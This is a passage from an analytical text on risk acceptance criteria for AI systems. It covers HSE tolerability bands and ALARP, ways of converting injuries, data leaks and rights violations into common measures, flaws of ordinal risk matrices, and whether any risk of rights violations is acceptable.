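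- **There is a reason to treat the background as normal.** The argument for MEM is that a slight addition to an ordinary risk is tolerable. If the existing rate is itself a wrong that people are trying to end, its size cannot justify adding to it.
- **Contributions from different systems add up.** A regulator needs a common unit to tell whether the total is still small. Yearly probabilities of death can simply be summed as long as they are low.

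### Non-fatal injury

Injury comes close to meeting all three conditions. Hospitals and insurers record serious injuries, although minor ones often go unreported. Suppose the records show that 1 in 500 people in the safest age group suffers a serious injury each year. A 5% share would allow a new system to add an annual risk of 1 in 10,000.

Applying the principle to injuries would require identifying the safest age group again. Children aged 5 to 15 rarely die in accidents, but they often break bones, so another age group may well have the lowest injury rate. EN 50126 offers a shortcut by converting deaths into injuries, but the ratio between them varies too much for one figure to give the background injury rate everywhere. Eurostat counted 548 serious injuries on EU railways in 2024, fewer than the number of deaths, whereas non-fatal crashes on French roads far outnumber fatal ones.

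Much of the background is also normal in the required sense. People play football and ride bicycles knowing that they may get hurt, and few would want a society that prevented every sprain. Injuries at work that an employer could easily have prevented are less normal in this sense. A regulator could leave them out of the background, which would make the limit stricter.

Injuries have to be sorted into classes of severity before they are added up, since a bruise and a broken spine can't be counted as equal. If each class has its own background rate and limit, injuries can be added up within it. MEM for injuries is therefore feasible, but it has the same weaknesses as the original on benefit, cost and the number of systems.

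### Financial fraud

Victim surveys and bank records give at least a rough background rate for fraud too. Suppose 3% of adults in a country lose money to fraud each year. A 5% share would allow one AI system, such as a voice-cloning service, to raise this rate by 0.15 percentage points, which is 75,000 additional victims a year in a country with 50 million adults.

The method fails here because nobody regards the existing 3% as normal. That rate results from thousands of crimes, which the state is trying to reduce. Tying the allowance to it would also reward failure. If a country's police neglected fraud and the rate rose to 6%, the country would have to let each new system add twice as many victims. The same objection applies to rights violations, because past discrimination does not justify allowing more of it.

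A provider could fairly reply that it does not defraud anyone, and that criminals misuse its service as they misuse telephones and bank transfers, which society accepts although some fraud passes through them. A limit of zero would therefore be unreasonable for a useful service. But people accept telephones because they are useful and because blocking every fraudulent call would be impractical, not because of how much fraud already exists. MEM considers neither the benefit of a service nor the difficulty of preventing its misuse.

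Adding up contributions is difficult as well. A single scam may involve a voice-cloning service, a social network and a bank. If each company counts the whole loss, the total is three times too high, and if each attributes the loss to the others, the total is zero. Fraudsters also move to whichever service has the weakest controls, so one provider's improvement can increase fraud on another's service. Counting victims ignores how much each one lost, while adding up euros treats €500 taken from a pensioner with no savings the same as €500 taken from a millionaire.

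Financial losses also differ from deaths in that a company can refund them. A provider that promptly refunds every victim removes much of the harm, though not the distress or the lost time. MEM does not account for compensation, since nobody can refund a death. Haugen and Rausand note that the usual criterion for financial risk is a simple cost-benefit calculation, and that authorities seldom deal with it. That is adequate when a company risks its own money, but when the losses fall on other people, a regulator also has to decide who pays them back.

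## Tolerability bands: an upper limit, a lower limit and a duty in between

Unlike minimum endogenous mortality, tolerability bands take account of what a safety measure costs. They do so mainly in the middle band, where a company may run a risk only if it has reduced that risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

HSE uses these figures for the yearly probability that a particular person dies:

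| Band | Workers | Public | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Take every reasonably practicable measure and review the risk periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Keep the risk under control; usually no further action |

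The limit usually applies to a hypothetical person, such as someone who works full time beside the hazard. Otherwise, an employer could meet it by replacing its workers every few weeks to keep each one's exposure short.

### Where the figures come from

HSE first published the framework in a 1988 report on nuclear power stations, with a further edition in 1992. In 2001, *Reducing risks, protecting people* extended it to the other hazards that HSE regulates.

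The limit for workers is the highest risk that a large group of them could tolerate for much of a working life. The limit for the public is ten times stricter because other people impose the risk on them. Both figures came from the activities that are hardest to control. HSE concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite", and most industries have much lower risks. In 1999/2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died in accidents at work.

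HSE justifies the lower limit by comparing it with everyday risks. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's risk of dying is about 1 in 100 a year, so an extra 1 in a million increases it by a ten-thousandth. The electricity supply poses a risk of about that size, and few people worry about it.

A regulator may act even when the average risk is below the lower limit. In the late 1990s, gas accidents killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Great Britain each year, which is below that limit. HSE still took action against landlords who skipped cheap safety checks, because they were putting their tenants, who were often young, at greater risk.

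HSE (2025) announced that it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors and had moved the 2001 document to the National Archives, but did not intend to change the framework's principles. HSE says on its current website that it still relies on them, and that the framework is not guidance for companies, though some industry bodies use it to shape their own decisions.

### What "reasonably practicable" means

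British law requires companies to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, whichever of the three bands the risks fall in. The bands themselves are policy. No legal duty requires a risk to be tolerable or broadly acceptable, according to *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator.

The Court of Appeal explained "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). The owner of a hazard must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and may refuse a measure only by proving that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. An ordinary cost-benefit test would allow the owner to refuse whenever the costs exceeded the benefits, even slightly.

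HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

For chemical plants, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, turned the test into two questions, "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" A company cannot answer the second by saying it lacks the money, because HSE excludes a firm's ability to pay from the calculation, so that struggling and prosperous firms face the same standard.

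Most decisions don't involve a cost-benefit analysis, because HSE expects companies to start from established good practice. It does not let them use such an analysis to justify anything less. The analysis matters mainly where good practice is missing, out of date or hard to apply.

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views by the association of British pipeline operators, expresses the test as a formula. A company may refuse a measure if

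costs ÷ benefits > disproportion factor.

The factor depends on the risk that people already face. HSE's rules of thumb go back to its evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. HSE gives a factor of up to 3 for workers, 2 for members of the public at low risk and 10 for those at high risk. In the withdrawn guidance on chemical plants, the minimum factor in the middle band was 1, and HSE suggested a maximum of 10 near the upper limit. HSE had no formula for the values in between.

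This leaves a lot of room for argument. If a measure is worth £1 million, a factor of 3 obliges the company to spend up to £3 million on it, and a factor of 10 up to £10 million. An industry comment attached to a note by McConnell (2004) warned that choosing the factor subjectively could lead to disputes. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) now recommends a factor of 10 for pipelines unless an operator has already set its own. This is simpler and favours safety where the risk is low.

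### A worked example: sensors in a warehouse

Suppose 200 people work in a warehouse among AI-guided vehicles. In a typical year, the vehicles cause four injuries that keep someone off work for at least a week and 20 less serious ones. Each worker also has a 1 in 20,000 yearly risk of being killed by a vehicle, which falls in the middle band. Better sensors would halve all three figures. They would cost £1.6 million to install and £50,000 a year to maintain, and would last ten years.

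HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* lists the cost of each harm in 2025 prices. Each figure covers lost output, medical care and other costs, plus an estimate for lost quality of life or, for a death, loss of life.

| Harm | Prevented per year | Value of each | Yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury with at least 7 days off work | 2 | £45,600 | £91,200 |
| Injury with up to 6 days off work | 10 | £1,300 | £13,000 |
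| Death | 0.005 | £2,264,000 | £11,320 |
| Total | | | £115,520 |

The company then has to discount future amounts, because people generally prefer to receive benefits early and pay costs late. HSE recommends a rate of 3.5% a year for costs. It uses a lower effective rate of 1.5% for safety benefits, because people value safety more as they grow richer. Over ten years, the benefits come to about £1.07 million and the costs to about £2.02 million, so the costs are about 1.9 times the benefits.

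An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the sensors. With a disproportion factor of 3, the company has to buy them.

If the sensors prevented only a quarter of the harm instead of half, the ratio would be 3.8 and the company could refuse them. HSE therefore wants companies to vary their assumptions, especially when they use a calculation to argue against a measure. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* explains that companies also have to count any risk the measure shifts to other people. If the new sensors slowed the vehicles and other staff had to lift more boxes by hand, the extra back injuries would reduce the benefit.

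Deaths account for only a tenth of the benefit here. Leaving them out would raise the ratio from 1.9 to 2.1 without changing the decision. The calculation therefore works for any harm that has a price, although a wrongful rejection is much harder to price than a broken arm.

The disproportion factor is harder to separate from deaths, because it depends on how close people's risk of death is to a limit. Suppose the vehicles often crushed feet but could never kill anyone. The risk of death would be zero, putting it in the lowest band. The withdrawn guidance assumed that, in this band, companies following good practice had to consider only obvious and cheap extra measures. Taken literally, it would have required little beyond good practice from this company, however many feet its vehicles crushed. The legal duty covers injuries too, so a court might well disagree.

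### An equity limit above a utility test

The bands apply the equity limit first and the utility test only below it.

Suppose each warehouse worker instead had a 1 in 500 yearly risk of death, and removing the danger would cost £100 million. The vehicles would kill 0.4 workers a year on average. Using HSE's value for preventing a death, avoiding those deaths over ten years would be worth about £8.4 million, so the cost would be about twelve times the benefit. The company could carry on under a utility test with a factor of 10, but not under the upper limit, because nobody should have to bear a risk that high to save an employer money.

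An upper limit alone would let the company stop reducing the risk at 1 in 1,001, even if a £500 software update could halve what remains. The test that applies below the limit requires the update, but MEM would not.

ONR lets a facility operate above the upper limit if it has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term, but expects a plan to reduce it as soon as possible. For example, some nuclear stores hold so much hazardous material that closing them would not remove the risk. If the limit is set in law, as it is for workers' radiation doses, the company must restore compliance.

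Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that any other acceptance criterion could in theory replace ALARP in the middle band, such as using the best available technology or obtaining the consent of the people affected. A developer of frontier models might also have to gather more information, test the model more thoroughly or notify a regulator that could veto its release.

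GAMAB could also serve as the rule for the middle band. A city could ban any driverless shuttle that exceeded a fixed injury rate for pedestrians, and allow the others only if they were at least as safe overall as its buses. The fixed limit would stop the operator from offsetting a serious danger to pedestrians with greater safety for passengers.

These alternatives differ in how much protection they give. Requiring the best available technology can lead to spending far out of proportion to the benefit. Consent works for a patient who chooses an AI adviser, but not for a pedestrian who meets a driverless car. Notifying a regulator reduces risk only if the regulator acts.

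### Criticisms and replies

Companies may treat a limit as a target. A plant that cuts its workers' risk of death from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,100 is no longer in the unacceptable band, and its managers may stop there, although the risk is still about 20 times that of construction workers in 1999/2000. Changing an assumption in a risk estimate is also usually cheaper than modifying a machine, and Koessler and colleagues add that thresholds tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates.

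Legally, the duty continues below every limit. ONR says even its lower limits are "not a green light" to stop considering improvements. But it also says it will generally not use its resources to seek improvements below them, so a company that stops there has little to fear. The requirement to follow good practice is a better safeguard, because HSE applies it whatever the estimated risk.

Another criticism is that the test weighs certain costs against probable benefits. The warehouse company knows the quoted price of the sensors but can only estimate how many injuries they would prevent. If its managers doubt the estimate, they will be inclined not to buy the sensors.

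The disproportion factor gives some protection when analysts underestimate a measure's benefit. With a factor of 3, the company must still buy a measure that is worth its cost even if analysts put the benefit at only a third of its true value. A factor of 10 allows for a tenfold underestimate. Estimates of how much an AI model would help someone build a biological weapon could be wrong by more than that.

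UKOPA, following the Irish energy regulator, tells operators to apply the precautionary principle when they cannot assess a measure's benefit with enough certainty. Under this principle, uncertainty does not justify inaction. A company therefore cannot ignore a danger just because nobody has measured it, but the principle does not specify how much the company should spend.

Koessler and colleagues also report complaints that ALARP is vague, encourages harmful caution and stifles innovation. The dispute over factors shows that it is vague. On innovation, HSE replies that the test sets a goal and, unlike a detailed rulebook, leaves companies free to choose their methods.

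People also use the figures for purposes they were never meant for. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, describe errors they saw as safety consultants to industry. Some analysts divide the limit for one person by the number of people at risk, so a group of ten gets a limit ten times as strict. But an individual limit does not depend on how many others are in danger, and HSE has separate criteria for accidents with many deaths.

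A more dangerous error is to compare accident scenarios one at a time with a limit on someone's total risk. Suppose a plant has 20 possible accidents, each with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing a particular worker. Each risk is a tenth of the 1 in 1,000 limit, but together they give the worker a risk of 1 in 500, twice the limit. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it checked cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control separately against a limit meant for their combined risk.

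It is also unclear which risks the total should include. HSE's diagram of the bands shows the risk from one hazardous activity, whereas Stanley and colleagues count every hazard a person faces at work and at home. If each AI service counts as an activity, someone who uses 200 of them could be exposed to 200 separate allowances of risk, as under MEM. A limit on the combined risk would avoid this, but no single provider could tell whether its users were within it.

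Stanley and colleagues blame users for these errors rather than the bands, which is fair, but such errors are likely whenever people borrow a number without the reasoning behind it. HSE welcomes companies copying its approach, provided they allow for the different context in which a regulator uses it.

### The bands without a death rate

HSE has fitted its workplace exposure limits, which are not expressed as probabilities of harm, into the bands. In 2001, it had two types of limit for breathing in harmful substances. A maximum exposure limit usually applied to substances that had serious effects and no identifiable safe level. Exposure above this limit was intolerable, and employers had to keep exposure as far below it as reasonably practicable. An occupational exposure standard applied where HSE could identify a level with minimal risk to health, and this level was in or near the broadly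 acceptable band.

A regulator could treat the university admissions tool in the same way. Suppose the regulator set an upper limit of 2 wrongful rejections per 100 qualified applicants in any group, and a lower limit of 1 in 1,000. The tool's average of 1 in 200 would fall in the middle band. But applicants with vocational certificates face a risk of 3 in 100, so the provider would have to bring that risk below the upper limit or withdraw the tool. For the other applicants, whose risk is about 1 in 450, the provider would still have to take any reasonably practicable measure to reduce it.

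The duty to keep improving does not depend on deaths either. It requires companies to review new methods from time to time and adopt those whose cost is not grossly disproportionate. HSE calls it a fallacy that ALARP requires them to raise their standards continually. In the less favourable version of the warehouse example, the company could refuse the sensors because the ratio was 3.8. If the installation price later fell to £800,000, the ratio would drop to 2.3 and the company would have to buy them. The price and performance of AI safeguards can change within months, so providers would need to review them often.

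A stricter practice at one company does not automatically bind other companies. HSE inspectors may enforce it only after HSE has evaluated it and recognised it as good practice. New evidence can justify weaker controls if it shows that a hazard is much less dangerous than people thought.

The numerical limits for death do not suit other harms. A limit of 1 in a million a year makes sense for death because it is tiny beside the risk of dying that everyone already faces, but it would be absurdly strict for the risk of losing €20. The upper limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, would be far too lenient for some rights violations. If face-recognition software led to wrongful arrests at that rate, police in a country of 50 million would arrest 5,000 innocent people a year. HSE says its limits came from long deliberation and negotiation, and regulators would have to repeat that process for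 each new kind of harm.

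## Putting injuries, losses and rights on one scale

GAMAB compares totals, MEM adds up small contributions, and the tolerability bands weigh harm against cost. All three therefore need harms that people can count and compare. Engineers and economists have several ways to convert one harm into another, most of them designed for injuries. Three invented cases show how far these conversions reach:

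- A delivery robot knocks down a 40-year-old woman. She breaks her thigh bone, spends three nights in hospital and recovers in four months.
- A hospital's AI assistant leaks the medical records of 10,000 patients.
- The admissions tool wrongly rejects a qualified applicant.

### Injuries as fractions of a death

For its railway safety targets, the EU counts one serious injury as 0.1 deaths. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5 June 2009* (2009) gives no derivation. The 1999 edition of EN 50126 applies the same ratio to MEM, so the limit of 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year becomes 10⁻⁴ serious injuries or 10⁻³ light ones. These factors of ten look like conventions rather than measured values.

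British law defines a seriously injured person as someone who spends more than 24 hours in hospital after an accident (*The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006*). By that definition, the woman with the broken thigh counts as a tenth of a death, and a man whom the robot paralysed for life would count the same.

The British rail safety body RSSB uses a finer scale, set out in its glossary *GB mainline railway*. Its older weights also equated ten major injuries with one death, and in 2007 and 2008 it ran a project, *The Weighting of Non-Fatal Injuries*, to give such weights a "clear robust justification". The current version equates one death with 8 "specified" injuries to staff, which include most fractures, or with 40 injuries that send a passenger or bystander straight to hospital. A broken thigh therefore counts as an eighth of a death for a track worker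 but a fortieth for a passenger. The passenger weight is probably lower because it is an average over everyone who goes straight to hospital, including people with slight injuries. Such an average may suit a year's statistics for a whole network, but it is misleading for a robot that mainly breaks bones.

RSSB also counts most cases of shock or trauma without physical injury as a thousandth of a death. It devised this category for people who are involved in railway incidents or witness them. If distress over a privacy breach also qualified, the hospital's leak could count as ten deaths, which few people would accept. These scales don't cover the harm to the rejected applicant unless her distress also counts as shock.

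### Years of healthy life

Health researchers use the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which measures lost years of healthy life:

DALYs = years lost to early death + (disability weight × years lived with the condition)

A weight of 0 means full health, and 1 means a state as bad as death. For the Global Burden of Disease study, which compares illnesses and injuries worldwide, researchers described pairs of people with different conditions and asked thousands of members of the public which person was healthier. They used further questions about preventing deaths and illness to place the answers between 0 and 1.

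A broken thigh bone has a weight of about 0.1, so four months of it comes to about 0.03 DALYs. If the woman had died, she would have lost about 45 years. By this measure, roughly 1,350 such fractures equal one death, compared with ten under the EU weight. Paralysis of both legs has a weight of about 0.3 even with treatment, which over 45 years comes to 13.5 DALYs, or 0.3 deaths. If these weights are roughly right, the EU figure of 0.1 is far too high for the fracture and too low for the paralysis.

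DALYs measure only health. Suppose the leak gives 1,000 of the 10,000 patients six months of mild anxiety, which has a disability weight of 0.03. The total is 15 DALYs, a third of the loss from one death at age 40. A patient who never hears about the leak counts as unharmed, even if an employer has read her file and turned her down for a job because of it. The rejected applicant also scores zero unless she falls ill.

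### What people would pay

Economists derive money values from surveys of what people would pay to reduce a risk. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay €30 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay €3 million for a measure that prevents one death on average, so economists value preventing a death at €3 million. This figure applies to small reductions in many people's risk, not to saving one identified person.

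ERA's *Implementation Guidance on CSIs* (2022), from the EU's railway agency, adds medical and legal costs and lost production. Its EU averages, in 2016 prices, are €3.27 million for a death, €499,000 for a serious injury and €39,000 for a slight one. A serious injury is therefore worth 0.15 deaths, but the EU's safety targets use 0.1. The difference barely affects railway totals, since the 750 deaths and 548 serious injuries of 2024 come to 805 equivalent deaths at 0.1 and 833 at 0.15. For a delivery robot that often injures people but almost never kills, the higher ratio would raise the total by half.

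Researchers in Britain asked a national sample what they would pay to reduce the risk of various injuries, and expressed each answer relative to the value for death, according to TRL, a transport research organisation. Most people considered severe total disablement at least as bad as death. Officials therefore gave it the full value of a death and averaged it with milder injuries to get a single figure of £74,480 for a serious injury (Hansard, the parliamentary record, *HL Deb 08 December 1993 vol 550 cc77-8WA*, 1993). This average has the same fault as the EU weight, because it doesn't reflect the value of either a fracture or paralysis.

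The British values are not strictly on one scale either. TRL's *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road* points out that they include the gross lost output of people who are injured, but only the net lost output of people who die, which is their lost output minus what they would have consumed.

Surveys have further weaknesses. ERA warns that people may guess when asked about hypothetical choices, and may offer the same amount for a large safety improvement as for a small one. If they would pay €30 whether their risk fell by 1 or 3 in 100,000, researchers could value preventing a death at €3 million or €1 million, depending on which reduction they asked about. ERA recommends visual aids and practice questions to reduce the problem.

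Values also vary between countries. ERA lists €6.49 million for a death in Luxembourg and €1.73 million in Bulgaria, so a serious injury in Luxembourg, at €996,000, is valued at more than half as much as a death in Bulgaria. A company that used national values to decide where to make its robots safer would give Bulgarians about a quarter of the weight it gives Luxembourgers.

None of these tables includes a leaked medical record, but researchers could ask people to compare the risk of a leak with the risk of death. *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007) used this approach to compare different causes of death. The researchers asked 78 people in focus groups which of two small risks they would rather see increase, and how large that increase would have to be before they switched to the other. Someone who is indifferent between an extra 1 in 1,000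 chance of a leak and an extra 1 in a million chance of death treats a leak as one-thousandth as bad as a death.

The answers might depend on how the leak happened. In another part of the same research, people gave clear priority to preventing the deaths of blameless rail passengers over those of car drivers at fault. When Chilton and colleagues adjusted for blame, this preference fell to a ratio of 1.16 to 1. Most people may therefore consider it a worse harm when a hospital leaves records on an open server than when it loses them to a skilled attacker.

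An economist could estimate the rejected applicant's lost earnings. If each rejection delays a career by a year and costs €30,000, the tool's 100 errors cost €3 million, slightly less than the EU average value for one death. But this figure covers only the delay, so it is the same whether the tool loses a file at random or marks an applicant down for her nationality. Asking her what she would pay for a fair decision would not solve this problem, because the question assumes that she isn't already entitled to one.

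| Conversion | Broken thigh bone | One leaked medical record | Wrongful rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU railway weight and EN 50126 | 0.1 deaths | No figure | No figure |
| British railway weights | 1/8 of a death for staff, 1/40 for a passenger | 1/1,000 if distress counts as shock | 1/1,000 if distress counts as shock |
| DALYs | About 0.03 | Only resulting illness | Only resulting illness |
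| Money | About €500,000 | No standard value | Lost earnings only |

### Severity scales for human rights

Human rights specialists usually rank harms without converting them into deaths or money. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies judge a harm's severity by its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and its remediability (whether those people can return to a position at least as good as before).

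The broken thigh is grave, but it affects one person and heals. The leak affects thousands, and nobody can make the records secret again. The university can remedy the rejection if it finds the mistake within weeks, but can do little ten years later. Gravity, the number of people affected, or the difficulty of remedy can each make a harm severe, so a grave injury is still severe when it has few victims. Under the principles, a company that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe, but the principles do not set a level at which it may stop.

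The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, uses similar criteria in HUDERIA, its method for assessing the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its committee on AI adopted the method in November 2024. Assessors consider scale, scope, reversibility and probability, and consult people whom the system may affect. They have to combine these judgements themselves, because the method has no pass mark.

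Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, propose a scheme with pass marks for the rights assessments that the EU AI Act requires of some organisations using high-risk AI. Assessors score each right in the EU Charter separately, in four steps:

1. They rate the intensity of the harm and the effort needed to remedy it from 1 to 10, and average the two to get severity.
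2. They rate the likelihood of harm from 1 to 10. Once the system is in use, they average this with a "robustness" score, which is 10 minus the system's accuracy out of 10.
3. They multiply severity by probability, which gives a result of up to 100.
4. They give this result a weight of 70% and add 30% of the score from a general questionnaire about the system.

A system passes with a final score below 50, needs mitigation or monitoring between 50 and 75, and cannot go ahead as planned at 75 or above. Some questionnaire answers, such as that nobody can override the system's decisions, halt the assessment immediately. These blocking answers and the separate score for each right are the best parts of the scheme, because they prevent a company from offsetting unfair trials with excellent data protection.

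The arithmetic is less convincing. Suppose a system threatens a catastrophic harm that is almost impossible to remedy, so assessors give it 10 for severity and 10 for difficulty of remedy, but they consider the harm unlikely and give it 4 for likelihood. If the questionnaire score is 50 out of 100, the final score is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 50 = 43, and the system passes. After launch, an accuracy of 95% gives a robustness score of 0.5. Even if assessors then raise the likelihood to 10, the final score is only about 52, so the system needs mitigation but does not have to be stopped.

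The scheme is also insensitive to unfair treatment. The admissions tool correctly assesses 99.5% of qualified applicants overall but 97% of those with vocational certificates. The error rate for applicants with vocational certificates is six times the average, but using it instead of the average would raise the final score by less than one point. Cosentini and colleagues acknowledge that their weights and thresholds are arbitrary and call them a starting point. Better weights would not fix the underlying problem that the scores are ordinal.

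### Why ordinal scores cannot be multiplied

Ordinal severity scores rank harms but do not measure how much worse one is than another. A 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so adding or multiplying the scores can put risks in the wrong order.

Many companies use a risk matrix, a grid that combines a score for probability with one for severity. Suppose the admissions provider uses one to compare two faults. It scores a fault's yearly probability as 1 if it is below 0.1%, 2 if it is up to 1%, 3 up to 10%, 4 up to 50% and 5 above that. It scores severity as 1 for fewer than 10 wrongful rejections, 2 for 10 to 99, 3 for 100 to 999, 4 for 1,000 to 9,999 and 5 for 10,000 or more.

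| | Misreading a rare certificate | Faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in a year | 60% (score 5) | 0.9% (score 2) |
| People wrongly rejected | 15 (score 2) | 9,000 (score 4) |
| Product of scores | 10 | 8 |
| Expected rejections per year | 9 | 81 |

The matrix ranks the certificate fault higher, although the faulty update causes nine times as many rejections on average. Adding the scores gives the same wrong order, 7 against 6. The ranking depends on the numbers that the provider chose for convenience to label the severity levels. If the provider relabelled them 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which preserves their order, the certificate fault would score 10 and the faulty update 16, reversing the ranking.

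Adding frequency and severity scores works approximately if every step on both scales multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor. On the Siemens railway engineers' frequency scale, for example, each step multiplies the frequency by about 3.2. Rounding can still reverse the order of two risks of similar size. The method also requires a measurable quantity, and there is none for the intensity of harm to human dignity. For countable harms, a provider is better off using the estimated numbers themselves, with a range for uncertainty.

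### When one risk should sink the whole system

Article 9 of the AI Act requires a provider to judge the remaining risk acceptable both for each hazard and overall. One unacceptable hazard is therefore enough to fail a system. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most capable models to make the same two judgements about large-scale risks. Neither text gives a formula for the overall judgement. Ziosi and colleagues list setting criteria and deciding whether to accept a risk among the stages of AI risk management with open problems, and deliberately propose no solutions.

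Both judgements are necessary because the first prevents the offsetting that GAMAB permits and the second stops a company from passing by splitting one hazard into ten. But rejecting a system over one hazard makes sense only if the limit for that hazard marks a level of harm that nobody should have to bear. If regulators set the limits lower, they could block a hospital assistant that prevents 100 serious injuries a year for leaking one record too many. Below properly set limits, the hospital can compare different harms without first agreeing on an exchange rate. Suppose one version of the assistant causes two serious injuries and 1,000 leaked records a year, and another causes three injuries and 200 leaks. The second is better overall only if avoiding 800 leaks is worth more than avoiding one injury. If avoiding an injury is worth €500,000, the break-even value is €625 per leak avoided,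 so the hospital only needs to know whether avoiding a leak is worth more or less than that. If one version caused fewer injuries and fewer leaks, the hospital could choose it without valuing either harm.

### Hard to measure, incommensurable or not for trade

Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, list eight problems with quantifying risks to fundamental rights. Under one of them, they argue that such risks are hard to estimate, that many rights can hardly be compared on a common scale, and that some, such as human dignity, should not be balanced against others at all. These three claims call for different responses.

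A harm is **hard to measure** when people lack the data or a good method. In hiring discrimination, for example, rejected candidates rarely see how the employer treated other applicants. The remedy is to collect better data, test the system with matched applications and report a range. Orwat and colleagues note that private providers hold much of the relevant knowledge, so outsiders often cannot check an estimate. This is a reason to demand access to that knowledge, and it does not show that the harm has no size.

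Two harms are **incommensurable** when no common unit captures what matters about both. A hospital may know that its assistant caused three injuries and 200 leaks but have no unit for adding them together. It can set a separate limit for each, as the French road rules do for fatal and non-fatal crashes, and use break-even values for choices below the limits. Whoever makes those choices still has to defend them, because choosing one version of the assistant over another implies a view about which harm is worse. A published exchange rate between the harms would make that view explicit, but Orwat and colleagues warn that numbers can give political decisions an "aura of objective truth", a phrase they take from earlier research.

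A harm is **not for trade** when no benefit to others justifies imposing it, even if everyone agrees on its size. For example, a worker's risk of death above HSE's upper limit is not for trade, although it is easy to measure. A loss of public trust is hard to measure, but a government may reasonably accept some of it in return for a better health service. Most rights are only partly protected from such trades, because the law allows some restrictions on them under strict conditions.

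Counting is useful even for harms that nobody may trade off. Even where discrimination is banned, the provider of the admissions tool must compare the tool's decisions across groups to find out whether it marks applicants down for their nationality.

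## Risks of rights violations

Suppose a welfare agency checks 1,000,000 benefit claimants a year for fraud. When it flags a claimant, it stops the payments until that person proves the claim is honest. The agency's staff wrongly flag 2% of claimants in every group. An AI tool would wrongly flag 1.5% of claimants overall, but 6% of a minority of 100,000 people and 1% of everyone else.

| | Wrongly flagged by staff | Wrongly flagged by the AI tool |
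|---|---|---|
| Minority (100,000 people) | 2,000 (2%) | 6,000 (6%) |
| Everyone else (900,000 people) | 18,000 (2%) | 9,000 (1%) |
| Total | 20,000 (2%) | 15,000 (1.5%) |

The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) warns that unjustly denying benefits threatens the right to social security, and that labelling people as fraudsters can undermine the presumption of innocence (*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The gap between the groups may also be indirect discrimination, which EU law defines as an apparently neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. When FRA interviewed organisations that build or use AI for public benefits, none mentioned a risk to the right to social security, though one said that people might lose income.

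### The case for a limit of zero

The strictest view is that no number of wrongful flags is acceptable:

1. To accept a residual risk is to let some people suffer a harm because preventing it would cost others too much.
2. A right protects its holder from suffering a harm merely so that others can benefit.
3. Therefore, nobody may accept a residual risk of rights violations, however small.

Orwat and colleagues similarly argue that accepting that a certain percentage of people will face a risk to their fundamental rights means accepting that those people do not have equal moral worth. Writers of technical standards have run into the same difficulty. In *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, a post on a standards forum, Prinzie observes that many methods exist for defining an acceptable risk to health and safety, but few for rights. She adds that a system's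 benefits typically cannot compensate for infringing a right, and gives the example of a wrongly rejected student.

Some lawyers trace the problem to the design of the AI Act. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes the Act's duty to accept or reject residual risks as "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, warn that combining product safety law with fundamental rights can fail if legislators and regulators ignore the structural differences between the two.

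The argument is most persuasive when an agency knows how to prevent errors but declines to pay for it. If 15,000 honest people lose their income so that the agency can employ fewer staff, most of the money saved goes to others.

### Justified limits, unavoidable errors and mere risks

One reply is that the law allows some interference with most rights. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that, under Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, limits on a right must be proportionate and respect its essence. The agency may therefore look at claimants' bank statements, although this intrudes on their privacy.

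This reply shows that some interference with rights is acceptable, but not that any violation is, because a justified interference is not a violation.

The distinction is still useful because some of the 15,000 wrongful flags may not be violations. The agency probably doesn't violate an honest claimant's rights if it asks her for one more payslip and keeps paying her in the meantime, but it probably does if it cuts off her income for two months without hearing her side. The agency can therefore prevent many violations by changing what happens after a flag, even if the tool is no more accurate.

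Another reply is that every institution that decides cases makes mistakes. Courts, for example, sometimes convict innocent people. *Real World Cases of Annex III AI Act applications* (MacLaren, Ceross and colleagues, 2024) aims to improve technical standards by collecting examples of AI systems that harmed people's rights, but it concedes that nobody can eliminate such risks completely. A welfare agency could guarantee zero wrongful flags only by never checking a claim or by closing, and closing would deprive a million people of support they have a right to.

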